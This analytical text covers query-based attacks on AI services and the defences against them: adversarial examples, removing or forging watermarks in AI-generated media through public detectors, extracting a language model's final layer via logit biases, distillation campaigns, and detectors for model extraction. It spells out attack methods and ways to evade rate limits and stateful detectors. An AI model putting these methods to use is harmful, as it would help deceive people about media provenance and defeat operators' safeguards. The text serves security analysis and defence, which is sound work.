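Real networks are more complicated, but Liu and colleagues cite a similar result for SignHunter, a score-based attack. Finding the right direction for the 20% to 30% of values that matter most was enough to fool ordinary networks more than 70% of the time.

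Adversarial training doesn't depend on hiding anything from the attacker. If no picture within the distortion limit gets a wrong label, an attack within that limit fails whether the attacker sees scores or only labels, however many accounts she has, and whether or not she sends queries. But adversarial training only reduces the share of pictures that have an adversarial example within the limit, and it may do little against larger distortions than the designer trained for.

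Adversarial training has had mixed results against query-based attacks. Qin and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 resisted Square Attack on only 15.9% of ImageNet pictures. Liu and colleagues report that in their 2026 tests, DPAttack beat earlier label-only attacks on both adversarially trained and ordinary models, especially with few queries. A good starting direction therefore still helps against a hardened model, but an attack that beats its rivals on such a model can still fail on many pictures.

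Adversarial training also makes the model less accurate on unaltered pictures. In the linear example, each value carries a little information about the right class, so a model that relies less on thousands of these weak clues is harder to fool but uses less of the available information. Chen, Carlini and Wagner found that a variant called ensemble adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%. With that increase, a service receiving a million honest queries a day would give 68,000 more wrong answers a day, while a stateful defence with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per query would wrongly flag 1,000. Chen and colleagues trained for a fairly large limit of 0.05, and a smaller limit could reduce accuracy less.

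### Attacking a copy

Transfer attacks often work because different models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Since the attacker has full access to her substitute model, she can calculate its exact gradient and take as many steps as she likes.

Quiring and colleagues attacked Broken Arrows with a substitute, a small neural network trained to tell marked images from unmarked ones. It had hidden layers of 120, 30 and 5 neurons. The training set had 40,000 greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels, half of them marked with the same secret key. The network received only the high-frequency part of each image, because the attacker knew the watermark was there. The attacker didn't need to know how the watermark worked.

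To remove a mark, they changed the frequencies step by step to lower the network's output, with a penalty to limit the damage, until the network classified the image as unmarked with confidence. They tried this on 250 marked images from a different photograph collection, and the real detector no longer found the mark in any of them. Random noise of similar strength didn't achieve this. Compared with the original unmarked images, the results had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 39.38 decibels, which means a typical difference of less than three grey levels. Attackers who had studied Broken Arrows by hand got better image quality, but this attack used a network trained on examples instead.

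Snake traps are unlikely to stop this kind of attack, because a small network learns the boundary's overall shape and misses tiny indents. The attacker also continues until she is well past the boundary.

A stateful defence wouldn't detect much either. If the attacker already knew which images were marked, she would need the detector only to check her results. If she had to run all 40,000 training images through it, she would send 160 queries for each of the 250 marks she removed, but most would be ordinary, unrelated photographs.

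The attack depended on favourable conditions. The attacker needs thousands of marked images and their unmarked originals, and owners rarely publish the originals. Quiring and colleagues suggest that she could use the detector to make unmarked versions, but that would take many of the queries she is trying to avoid. Every image also had the same key. If the owner used a new key for each image, the network would have no common pattern to learn.

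Someone attacking an image classifier can usually get training data more easily, because labelled photographs are widely available. Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute with a different network design on the same CIFAR-10 pictures as their target. The two attacks they tried, with changes of up to 0.05, transferred to the undefended target 73.8% and 59.1% of the time when any wrong label counted as success. When the attacker needed a particular wrong label, the success rate was only 18.8%.

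A knife seller can make up for a low success rate by taking more photographs. If each altered photograph has an independent 18.8% chance of being labelled "spoon", she needs about five on average. She sends each one only once, and none needs to be a near copy of another. However, a substitute trained on the target's own data is unusually good. According to Liu and colleagues, attacks that rely on substitutes do much worse if the substitute and the target have very different designs, such as a convolutional network and a transformer, or if their data differ.

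### A substitute and a few queries

An attacker whose picture doesn't transfer can still use the substitute to make a query-based attack shorter. An estimate from *m* random patterns in *d* dimensions has a cosine of about √(*m*/*d*) with the true gradient, so a substitute whose gradient has a cosine of *c* with the target's is worth about

*m* = *c*²*d*

score queries. With 150,528 dimensions, a cosine of just 0.1 is worth about 1,500 queries. If a different network design halves the cosine, the saving falls to about 380.

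ECLIPSE uses a substitute model only to decide which parts of a picture to probe, not to supply a gradient. The substitute, which has a different design from the target, produces a heat map of the parts that matter most for the label, and the attack gradually restricts its probes to those parts. Panebianco and colleagues used this to make the target label pictures of cats as dogs. But ECLIPSE took more queries than Square Attack, so its main advantage is that its finished pictures are less conspicuous.

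Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed a hybrid attack to evade their own stateful detector. The attacker makes copies of her picture with strong noise, which differ too much from one another to trigger many detections, and asks the target to label them. She also makes copies with very faint noise, but doesn't send them because she can safely assume they have the same label as the original. She then trains a small substitute model on both groups, attacks it, and hopes that the resulting picture also fools the target.

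The attack used 8,192 queries and triggered 82 detections, compared with 288 for Boundary Attack, but it succeeded on only 14% of pictures. It failed completely when the attacker needed a particular wrong label, because random noise rarely produced examples of that class. Chen, Carlini and Wagner also told the attacker how much noise to use, which she would normally have to find out.

### Pairing the two kinds of defence

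Chen, Carlini and Wagner knew that their detector couldn't stop a transfer attack, because the attacker sends a finished picture with no suspicious query history. They therefore paired it with ensemble adversarial training, in which the designer builds adversarial examples on several other models and adds them to the training data. The model learns to resist the kind of picture that an attacker would make on a substitute model. They tested this defence with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full limit in a single step, and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches step by step.

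| Test on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary model | With ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on unaltered pictures | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| FGSM transfer, any wrong label | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner transfer, any wrong label | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner transfer, particular wrong label | 18.8% | 1.0% |

If the middle two rows include pictures the model would have mislabelled anyway, the transfer attacks caused almost no extra errors. A seller who needs the label "spoon" would now have to try about 100 photographs instead of five. But a seller who will accept any wrong label may find the hardened model easier to fool without an attack, because it mislabels about one in seven unaltered pictures, up from one in 13.

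The substitute in this test was an ordinary model, but an attacker who knew about the defence could train hers adversarially in the same way. Its mistakes would then probably be more like the target's, so the figures in the table may be too low for such an attacker.

The training did much less against query-based attacks. When Boundary Attack aimed for a particular wrong label, it still succeeded on 95% of pictures, down from 100%. The training examples came from other models, so they didn't correct the target's own weaknesses, which an attacker can find by querying it. But the average number of queries in a successful attack rose from 14,700 to 19,928, and the number of detections rose from 288 to 391. The hybrid attack's success rate fell from 14% to 5%, while its number of detections stayed at 82.

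The pairing therefore worked against attacks that sent no queries and made attacks that sent thousands harder to carry out, but the newest label-only attacks fall between the two. If hardening lengthened DPAttack by the same proportion as Boundary Attack, its median successful run would grow from 39 queries to about 53, slightly more than the 50 that the detector has to save before it can flag anything. About half of the successful runs would then trigger a detection, but in most of those the attacker would lose only one account. QPA detects an attack after an average of 20 queries, so on a hardened model it would have more time to act, if it could still recognise the attacker's disguised pictures as near copies.

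## Public detectors of watermarks in AI-generated media

Companies that offer AI models increasingly hide watermarks in the pictures, sound and text the models produce, so that people can check where a file came from. The public needs a detector to do this, and a public detector gives attackers the same yes-or-no oracle that worried copy-protection designers in the 1990s. These detectors run on company servers rather than in players that attackers own, so defenders now have one advantage, which is that they can count, limit and record queries.

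An attacker may want to remove a watermark, for example to pass off a generated picture of a flood as a photograph. Or she may want to forge a watermark on a real photograph so that people dismiss it as generated.

### The detectors and their rules

According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the detector for Google's SynthID watermark also recognises media from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and will soon cover Apple. Google's *SynthID Detector & Backstory onboarding form*, last updated in June 2026, limited access to working journalists and verification professionals with a corporate email address. In October 2026, Google opened the detector to anyone who signs in. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the site has daily limits, bans automated bulk checking and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours.

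The earlier restriction did not shut attackers out completely, because anyone with an account could already check images for watermarks in Google's Gemini app. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* puts the limit at about ten images in any 24 hours, a third of the initial limit in the second BOWS contest.

OpenAI has a public website that checks images, audio files and PDFs, and its *Content provenance* describes an interface that lets developers' programs run checks. Google's site also recognises OpenAI's media, so an attacker who reaches her limit with one company can probably continue with the other. *WRATH*, by Jiang, Hu and colleagues, describes another detector, which Amazon offered for images from its Titan generator.

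| Detector | Who can use it | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector site | Anyone who signs in, within daily limits | Detected or not detected; for video and audio, also which segments carry the mark |
| Google's Gemini app | Anyone who signs in; about 10 images, 10 videos and 10 audio files in any 24 hours | Detected, not detected or unclear; for video, also which parts carry the mark |
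| OpenAI's website | The public | Whether the file carries a watermark or other sign of origin that OpenAI supports |
| OpenAI's developer interface | Developers with an access key | Detected or not detected |
| Amazon's Titan detector, as Jiang and colleagues describe it | The public, through a programming interface | Not detected, or detected with low, medium or high confidence |

Amazon's confidence levels help an attacker because a drop from high to medium shows that an edit has weakened the watermark without removing it. Reporting results for each segment also reveals more than one bit per query, since an attacker can get ten answers by submitting one video with ten segments.

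### An attack on Amazon's detector

Jiang and colleagues treated all three of the detector's confidence levels as a yes. Their attack exploits the need for a watermark to survive ordinary editing. They applied 12 kinds of edit, such as compression and rotation, to one marked picture and used the detector to find which edits destroyed the mark. They then generated 1,000 marked pictures, at a cost of about $14.40, and trained a neural network to find the features that the destructive edits disturb and the harmless ones leave intact. Those features probably carry the mark, so an attacker can disrupt them to remove it or imitate them to forge it.

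The attack needed fewer than 100 detector queries for each of the seven watermarks tested, and after that it can remove the same watermark from further pictures without more queries. It removed Amazon's watermark from 95% of pictures. The changes scored about 0.02 on a measure of visible difference where 0 means identical and anything below 0.1 is generally acceptable. Older attacks, which regenerate the picture with another AI model and don't query the detector, removed the watermark from every picture but scored at least 0.19. The main benefit of querying Amazon's detector was therefore better image quality.

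Forgery was much less successful against Amazon's detector, which found a mark in 14% of the forged pictures on average, compared with 3.5% of the same pictures before the attack. Jiang and colleagues raised the detection rate by 29 to 99 percentage points for the other six watermarks, all from academic research.

They didn't test SynthID, so it is unclear whether the attack would work on it. But a limit like Gemini's ten image checks a day would do little to stop this kind of attack, since 100 queries would take ten days with one account or one day with ten. The limit is a greater obstacle to attacks that have to start again for every image. CGBA, the label-only attack that Gesny and Giboulot ran against Broken Arrows with 2,000 queries per image, would take 200 days per image with one account.

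### A watermark without a key

In *Neural Watermarking*, Tarhini, Noirault and colleagues attacked Watermark Anything, Meta's publicly released model. They call their main attack an oracle attack, but it uses more than a yes-or-no detector, because the attacker can also run the embedder, the program that adds the watermark. She uses the detector to read the hidden message in the target picture, then has the embedder put the same message into about 500 pictures of random noise. Averaging these pictures exposes a nearly periodic pattern, which she subtracts from the target.

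After the attack, the detector found the mark in only 25% of pictures, and the average peak signal-to-noise ratio was above 35 decibels. Forging the mark by adding the strongest parts of the pattern to unmarked pictures worked every time, with an average ratio of 46.2 decibels. Meta's own embedder changes pictures more, giving a ratio of about 36.9 decibels.

A second version of the attack estimates the pattern from a single marked picture, without using the embedder or the detector. When all the pictures carried the same message, this version removed the watermark slightly more often than the first at about the same picture quality, and the detector still flagged 20% of them. Closing the detector to the public would therefore not have protected this watermark. It has no secret key, so pictures with the same message carry a very similar pattern, which anyone can estimate.

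### Text, one word at a time

A text watermark works by influencing which words a language model chooses. In one scheme that Pang (2024), in *No free lunch in LLM watermarking*, tested, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the model favours the green ones. The detector counts the green words and calculates how far the count exceeds what chance would produce. If half the vocabulary is green and a text of *T* words contains *g* green ones, the score is

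*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / (½√*T*)

An unmarked text of 200 words has about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 green words is 4.2 standard deviations above that average, just over the detection threshold of 4.

If a public detector returns the score, an attacker can build a text word by word, using a language model to suggest several candidates for each word. The attacker submits each version to the detector and favours candidates that lower the score to remove a watermark, or raise it to forge one. Pang's removal attack lowered the median score to 1.43 and produced text about as fluent as the watermarked original. With five candidates per word, a 200-word text would take 1,000 queries.

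### Limiting and blurring the answers

Pang also tested a defence that adds random noise to the detector's score. In a 200-word text, changing one word from red to green raises the score by only 0.14, so a little noise hides the effect. Most texts score well above or well below the threshold, so the same noise rarely changes the verdict. At the best noise level, the forgery success rate fell to 0%, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%.

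The noise is less effective against removal than against forgery. If it hides which candidate words are green, the attacker chooses roughly at random, and about half of her words will be green, as in unmarked text. This removes the mark, but to forge one she has to choose green words much more often than chance.

This defence closely resembles the random zone in the Philips watermark detector, so an attacker with enough queries can average out the noise. Pang acknowledges that the noise makes forgery harder but doesn't hide everything, and recommends combining it with query limits, and with identity checks so that an attacker can't get around those limits by opening more accounts.

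Noise would probably do little against Jiang and colleagues' attack. The attacker only needs to know roughly how strong each kind of edit must be to destroy the watermark, and many of her queries are far from the detection threshold, where noise seldom changes the detector's answer.

Another old defence from watermarking is to have the detector return only yes or no. Jiang and colleagues expect that their attack would be more accurate if it used the confidence levels that Amazon's detector reports, so removing them should help a little. However, the attack succeeded without them.

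A stateful defence would have many similar queries to compare. Jiang and colleagues' attacker sends dozens of edited versions of one picture, including short binary searches over the strength of an edit, and Pang's attacker sends texts that differ by one word. Neither study measured how well a defence could recognise these queries. Blacklight's fingerprints would probably miss a rotated or cropped picture, but Chen, Carlini and Wagner's encoder might recognise it.

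A defence that compares queries across all accounts would also flag many honest users. When a picture goes viral, thousands of people may check copies that different websites have cropped or compressed. Comparing queries only within each account would avoid most of these false alarms, since few people check twenty versions of one picture. Google could do this because its users sign in. But if it relied on the fingerprints it keeps for 24 hours, an attacker could avoid a match by waiting a day between queries.

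### Varying the mark

A company can also make each answer less useful by varying the watermark, so that what an attacker learns from one picture doesn't apply to the next. Jiang and colleagues' attack appeared ineffective against RivaGAN, a watermark whose location depends on the picture's content. It also failed against another scheme, Gaussian Shading, when more than 20 different keys were used across 100 pictures. The attacker's network then distinguished marked pictures from unmarked ones correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing.

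Varying the watermark can create new weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues found that shifting a picture by a few pixels often removed watermarks that use cryptography to hide their pattern.

Pang found that when a language model used one key, an attacker who studied its output could forge the watermark 91% of the time. The rate fell to 13% with three keys and to nearly zero with more than seven. But different keys favour different words, so an attacker who sends the same prompt many times can average out their effects and recover the model's ordinary word choices. With more than seven keys, this removed the watermark more than 97% of the time. Both attacks query the language model, so limiting access to the detector wouldn't stop them.

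### Open or closed

Public detectors are useful because many people want to check media. Rijo reports Google's claim that people make about a million verification requests a day. If only journalists had access, someone who received a suspicious picture of a relative would have to find a journalist willing to check it. Public access also makes outside testing easier. Jiang and colleagues used Amazon's public detector to find the weakness in its watermark, then notified the company and withheld their code.

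The argument for keeping a detector closed is that attackers can't query it to check whether their edits have removed the watermark. In *The Efficacy of Transfer-based No-box Attacks on Image Watermarking*, Wu and Chandrasekaran (2024) tested attackers who trained substitute watermarking models and never queried the real detector. These attackers evaded detection at most 21.1% of the time when they lacked the detailed knowledge of the target's design and the many substitute models that earlier attacks of this kind had relied on. However, closing the detector is not enough, because some removal attacks don't need one. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) found that adding a second watermark on top of the first could erase the watermarks of several existing schemes.

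The harm an attack does also depends on how people interpret the detector's answers. Google's detector site says that a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI. People who take this seriously learn little from a negative result, so an attacker gains little by removing the mark. But Google's help page for Gemini tells users that if the app finds no SynthID mark, Google's AI did not create or edit the picture. If people believe this, an attacker gains much more by removing the mark. The same page also says that heavy editing can destroy the mark.

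A forged watermark may do more damage than a removed one, because people have more reason to trust a positive result. Adding noise to the detector's score protects better against forgery than against removal, at least for text, which favours keeping a public detector. But a genuine watermark doesn't show that the content is unchanged. In an attack that needs no detector, Pang had a language model alter fewer than three words in each watermarked text to make its content false, and 94% of the altered texts still passed as watermarked.

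A company could offer a public detector for one watermark and add a second watermark, with its own key, whose detector stays private. An attacker could use the public detector to remove the first mark but could not query the detector for the second. The second mark would follow the stronger copy-protection design from 2006, in which the owner keeps the detector. The two marks would have to be compatible. Bulychev and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a picture can often carry several watermarks with little loss of quality, but in their own tests some combinations erased the first mark.

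## Query defences on language-model services

A language model returns text instead of a label, which changes attackers' goals and queries. The largest known query attacks on language-model services aim to copy the model rather than fool it. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is a form of model extraction. Unlike the attack on decision trees, distillation copies the model's behaviour and not its parameters.

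Binary searches and gradient estimates used to attack image models don't carry over directly to language models, because prompts are discrete. A word can't be changed by 1% or blended halfway into another word, as an image can.

Similarity is also harder to measure for text than for images. "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" and "What's the best way to put an edge on a chef's blade?" are the same question in different words, while adding "not" to a long prompt can reverse its meaning. A fingerprint that compares short runs of values, like Blacklight's, would fail to match the two questions but would treat the long prompts with and without "not" as near copies. A defence for text needs an encoder that puts prompts with similar meanings close together, much as Chen, Carlini and Wagner's encoder did for altered versions of a picture.

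Near copies are also a normal part of legitimate traffic. If the marketplace uses a language model to write product descriptions, it may send the same 500-word instruction thousands of times a day and change only the product name. A defence that refused near copies would block this customer almost at once. A distiller, however, wants answers to many different tasks, so she has no reason to send near copies.

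Each answer also reveals much more than the single bit that a yes-or-no detector returns. If a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000, an answer of 500 tokens could carry up to 500 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 8,300 bits. The real figure is much lower because many tokens are predictable, but even half a bit per token would give 250 bits.

### How token probabilities revealed part of a model

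A language-model service must return text, but it can withhold the probabilities used to generate it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

Before choosing a token, a language model calculates a logit for every token in its vocabulary. In the last step, it multiplies a list of *h* numbers, *g*(*p*), which depends on the prompt *p*, by a fixed matrix *W*:

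*z*(*p*) = *W* · *g*(*p*)

The matrix has one row for each of the *l* tokens and only *h* columns. In the LLaMA models, for example, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192. Every list of logits is therefore a combination of the same *h* columns. If *l* were 3 and *h* were 2, each list of logits would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane.

An attacker can find the plane by collecting enough points. She sends more than *h* different prompts and puts the resulting lists of logits side by side in a matrix. The number of independent directions in that matrix grows with each prompt until it reaches *h*. She thus learns the model's width, which usually indicates something about its total size. She can also recover *W* from these directions, apart from an unknown *h* by *h* matrix that mixes its columns.

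The services didn't return complete lists of logits. They returned the log probabilities of only the five likeliest tokens, but they also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. By adding a large bias *B* to four unlikely tokens, an attacker could bring them into the top five alongside the likeliest token, *R*. If *y* stands for the returned log probabilities, each of the four then satisfies

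*zᵢ* − *z_R* = *yᵢ* − *y_R* − *B*

so each query gave her four more logits, measured relative to *R*. For babbage, *h* was 2,048, and finding it takes at least 2,048 logits for each of 2,048 prompts, or about a million queries. Carlini and colleagues put the cost at $2, with another $12 for the whole layer, and OpenAI confirmed that the width was right. They estimated that the last layer of two versions of GPT-3.5 would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't extract either. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer.

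Hiding token probabilities does not stop an attacker from recovering a model's logits if users can still set token biases. When the service returns only the chosen token, the attacker can use binary search to find how much bias another token needs before the model chooses it instead. This is a label-only attack in which the attacker varies the bias rather than editing an image. A more efficient version needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the service returned probabilities, so withholding them increased the number of queries about 15-fold.

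Every version of the attack needed the bias option, however, so a service could prevent all of them by removing it or replacing it with a list of tokens that the model must not use. Either change restricts what customers can send instead of what the service returns. An image classifier has no equally simple defence, because its customers must be free to upload any photograph.

The other defences that Carlini and colleagues considered closely resembled older ones and had similar drawbacks. Adding noise to the logits would make the model less useful. A designer could add meaningless extra dimensions to make the model look wider than it is, but this would protect only its width. Limiting biased queries per prompt would require a record shared across all accounts, which would create privacy risks. The limit would also have to be unrelated to the model's width, or an attacker could work out the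 width by finding the limit.

### What the interfaces return now

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after learning of the attack, to prevent it or make it more expensive. Neither has stopped offering log probabilities altogether. As of September 2026, OpenAI's developer reference still lists them as an optional output. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that requesting the top 20 works with GPT-4.1 nano, an older model.

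Google has been less consistent. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer using Gemini 1.5 Flash quotes an error message about a daily maximum for requests with log probabilities, which appeared after three calls. Google was therefore limiting its most informative answers separately from the rest. Dong (2025) then announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that the feature was officially introduced on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers, and Google Cloud's reference still describes it. But according to a user's post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return log probabilities, although 2.5 Flash does. The post doesn't establish whether Google is withholding them as a defence or just hasn't added them.

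Companies now put more effort into hiding a model's reasoning, the long working-out that many models write before they answer. A student model can learn more from worked solutions than from final answers. OpenAI's interface returns reasoning only in encrypted form, which a customer's program can send back in the next turn but can't read. Anthropic also encrypts Claude's reasoning and shows customers a summary. Like rounding a score, summarising removes information instead of scrambling it. It also has a similar drawback, since honest customers have less to go on when they want to check how the model reached its answer.

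### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted more than 16 million prompt-and-answer exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The campaigns averaged about 667 exchanges per account. Anthropic didn't say how long they lasted, but over a month that would be 22 exchanges a day, which is unremarkable for a programmer. To keep the total to one million, Anthropic would have had to limit each of these accounts to about 42 exchanges. Many honest customers would have reached that limit, and the companies behind the campaigns could have opened more accounts.

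The average number of exchanges per account also differed widely between the companies. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, Moonshot's accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, and the other two companies' accounts averaged fewer than 600.

According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts and replace banned accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation prompts with other customers' requests. The other customers' requests work like the cover queries in the decision-tree experiment, but the reseller is paid for them.

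Anthropic says it linked the accounts mainly through evidence other than the prompts, such as internet addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The accounts also sent tens of thousands of variations on one instruction, all aimed at the same narrow skill. But an honest business can produce that pattern too, as the product-description example shows.

Anthropic's own account is the only evidence for these figures. The post includes no logs that an outsider could check and no replies from the three companies, and it uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which Anthropic already supported. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) have since made similar accusations in a joint advisory on distillation, published in September, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. But its summary gives only broad totals, "billions of tokens across millions of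 exchanges", so it doesn't confirm the number of accounts.

Anthropic made further accusations later in the year. A Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), describes a June letter to two US senators about people linked to Alibaba. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. The table gives Anthropic's figures for exchanges and accounts, and averages calculated from them.

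| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | 667 | Period not given |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 1,152 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 | About 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,823 | 282 |
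| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 267 | 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |

A daily limit might have slowed Alibaba on its busiest day, but it could hardly have affected the Moonshot campaign, in which each account sent about six requests a day. Anthropic says these requests came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model, and that Moonshot passed them on to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training. If so, the requests would also have been hard to recognise from their content, because genuine users had written them.

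### Old defences under new names

In February, Anthropic listed four kinds of countermeasure. Three resemble defences from watermarking or image classification. The fourth, sharing information between companies, extends an older idea.

| Anthropic's countermeasure | Older counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" to detect distillation and coordinated accounts | Metadetectors, and Blacklight's record shared across accounts | Also uses evidence about who is sending the queries |
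| Sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities | A record shared across accounts | Links accounts at different companies |
| Stricter checks on educational, security-research and start-up accounts | The phone number or credit card that Chen, Carlini and Wagner relied on to make new accounts costly | Targets the kinds of account that attackers most often misused |
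| Changes that make answers less useful for distillation | Altered scores, and random answers after an alarm | Has to leave the text useful to honest customers |

By September, Anthropic had added identity checks for accounts that show signs of abuse, such as reselling access, and was banning those that failed. It also said it was trying to trace each group of proxy accounts to an organisation instead of treating the accounts one at a time. Bans alone had not been enough, because when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Newer Claude models also limit how new developer accounts can edit the earlier parts of a conversation, which restricts what customers can send, as removing the logit bias does.

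The security agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. A student model trained on such answers might turn out worse without its developer knowing why. This is a less obvious form of the random answers that Quiring and colleagues tried on decision trees, and it carries the same risk for customers flagged by mistake, who might put faulty code into use. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies check answer quality to detect such countermeasures. A company could, for instance, send the same coding task through two unrelated accounts and run the code from both.

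It is hard to tell how well these defences work. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, more than nine times the total it reported for all three companies in February. Distillation may have grown despite the new defences, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate in either account, per query or per customer, so outsiders cannot judge how many honest users its classifiers and bans affect.

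Outside commentators are pessimistic. Uren (2026) responded to the Alibaba accusation with *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and a Just Security commentary calling for sanctions describes companies' own technical defences as insufficient.

These campaigns ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of queries, so defenders have more time to respond than they would against a short evasion attack like DPAttack. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But blocking only part of a campaign may not be enough. Blocking 90% of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have left it with 1.3 million, and Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

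### Detecting extraction from the text

Independent evidence about detection comes from much smaller experiments. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that compares a batch of incoming prompts, from one account or many, with a store of past honest ones. It checks whether the batch as a whole covers a different mix of subjects and styles from normal, rather than whether any single prompt is malicious, because most extraction prompts look harmless.

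An encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and a formula gives the similarity of any two prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector then calculates a standard statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within the batch) + (average similarity within the honest sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

Suppose honest prompts have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another, attack prompts have 0.50, and an honest prompt and an attack prompt have 0.25. A batch of attack prompts then scores 0.50 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30, while a batch of honest ones scores about zero. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The service sets this threshold by comparing honest batches with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

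Liu, Guo and Dong tested 14 pairings of attack prompts with honest ones, using batches of 1,500. The table shows the results for their detector and for two of the six older methods they adapted to work the same way.

| Share of attack prompts in the batch | MMD | Mahalanobis distance | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false-positive rate per batch) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
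| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

A service that receives a million honest prompts a day would divide them into about 667 batches of 1,500. At a false-positive rate of 0.3% per batch, it would have about two false alarms a day. But each alarm could involve up to 1,500 customers, and the service would still have to find out which of them, if any, was responsible.

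PRADA, a 2019 detector designed for attacks on image classifiers, examines the distribution of distances between queries. When Liu, Guo and Dong applied it unmodified to text, it flagged 51.6% of honest users' streams and 49.0% of attackers', so its alarms did not help distinguish attackers from honest users. SEAT, another image defence, looks for pairs of similar queries, and it flagged 14.3% of honest streams and 15.0% of attackers'. Comparing queries can still work as a defence for text, but it requires different methods from these two.

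The MMD detector is less effective when attack prompts are mixed with ordinary ones. If a share *ρ* of the batch comes from an attacker, the expected score is *ρ*² times the score of a batch made up entirely of attack prompts. In the example above, it falls from 0.30 to 0.003 when 10% of the prompts are malicious and to 0.00075 when 5% are. Random variation in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the batch size, so if an attacker halves her share, the service needs batches about four times as large to detect her as reliably. In a test on five of the pairings, the detector caught 74.4% of batches with 5% attack prompts when the batches had 1,500 prompts, but only 1.2% when they had 100.

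In campaigns like those Anthropic described, an account that sent 667 distillation prompts and nothing else should be easy to detect, because the detector caught nearly all pure attack batches at every size tested. But a reseller's account that mixed in 19 ordinary requests for every distillation prompt would probably escape if the service checked that account on its own. Pooling accounts gives larger batches, but including unrelated accounts dilutes the attack further. On a service that handles 100 million requests a day, even Alibaba's 3 million would be only 3% of the total.

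An attacker can also choose prompts that look more like those from honest users. In the one setting where Liu, Guo and Dong tried this, the detection rate fell from 84% to 70% for batches with 5% attack prompts, but stayed at 100% for batches with at least 10%. The disguise also made the copied model less accurate. It correctly classified 67.4% of film reviews as positive or negative, down from 76.4%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger attacker might lose less accuracy.

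Attack prompts in the store of supposedly honest ones do more damage. When they made up 5% of the store, the detector wrongly flagged 62.7% of honest batches and caught only 0.3% of batches with 5% attack prompts, because its reference for normal traffic now included the attack. A service whose model has been distilled for months without the operator noticing could easily build such a store. Honest traffic also changes over time, for instance when a large customer launches a new product, but the tests used fixed collections of prompts and so did not cover such changes.

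Running a stateful defence on text takes some computing power, but the amount seems manageable. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which is meant to stop users from extracting a company's hidden instructions to its chatbot. It took an average of 33 milliseconds per query, a short delay for someone waiting for a paragraph of text. But it handled only 21.9 queries a second, compared with 35 to 39 for two defences that keep no record of queries, so a busy service would need more hardware.

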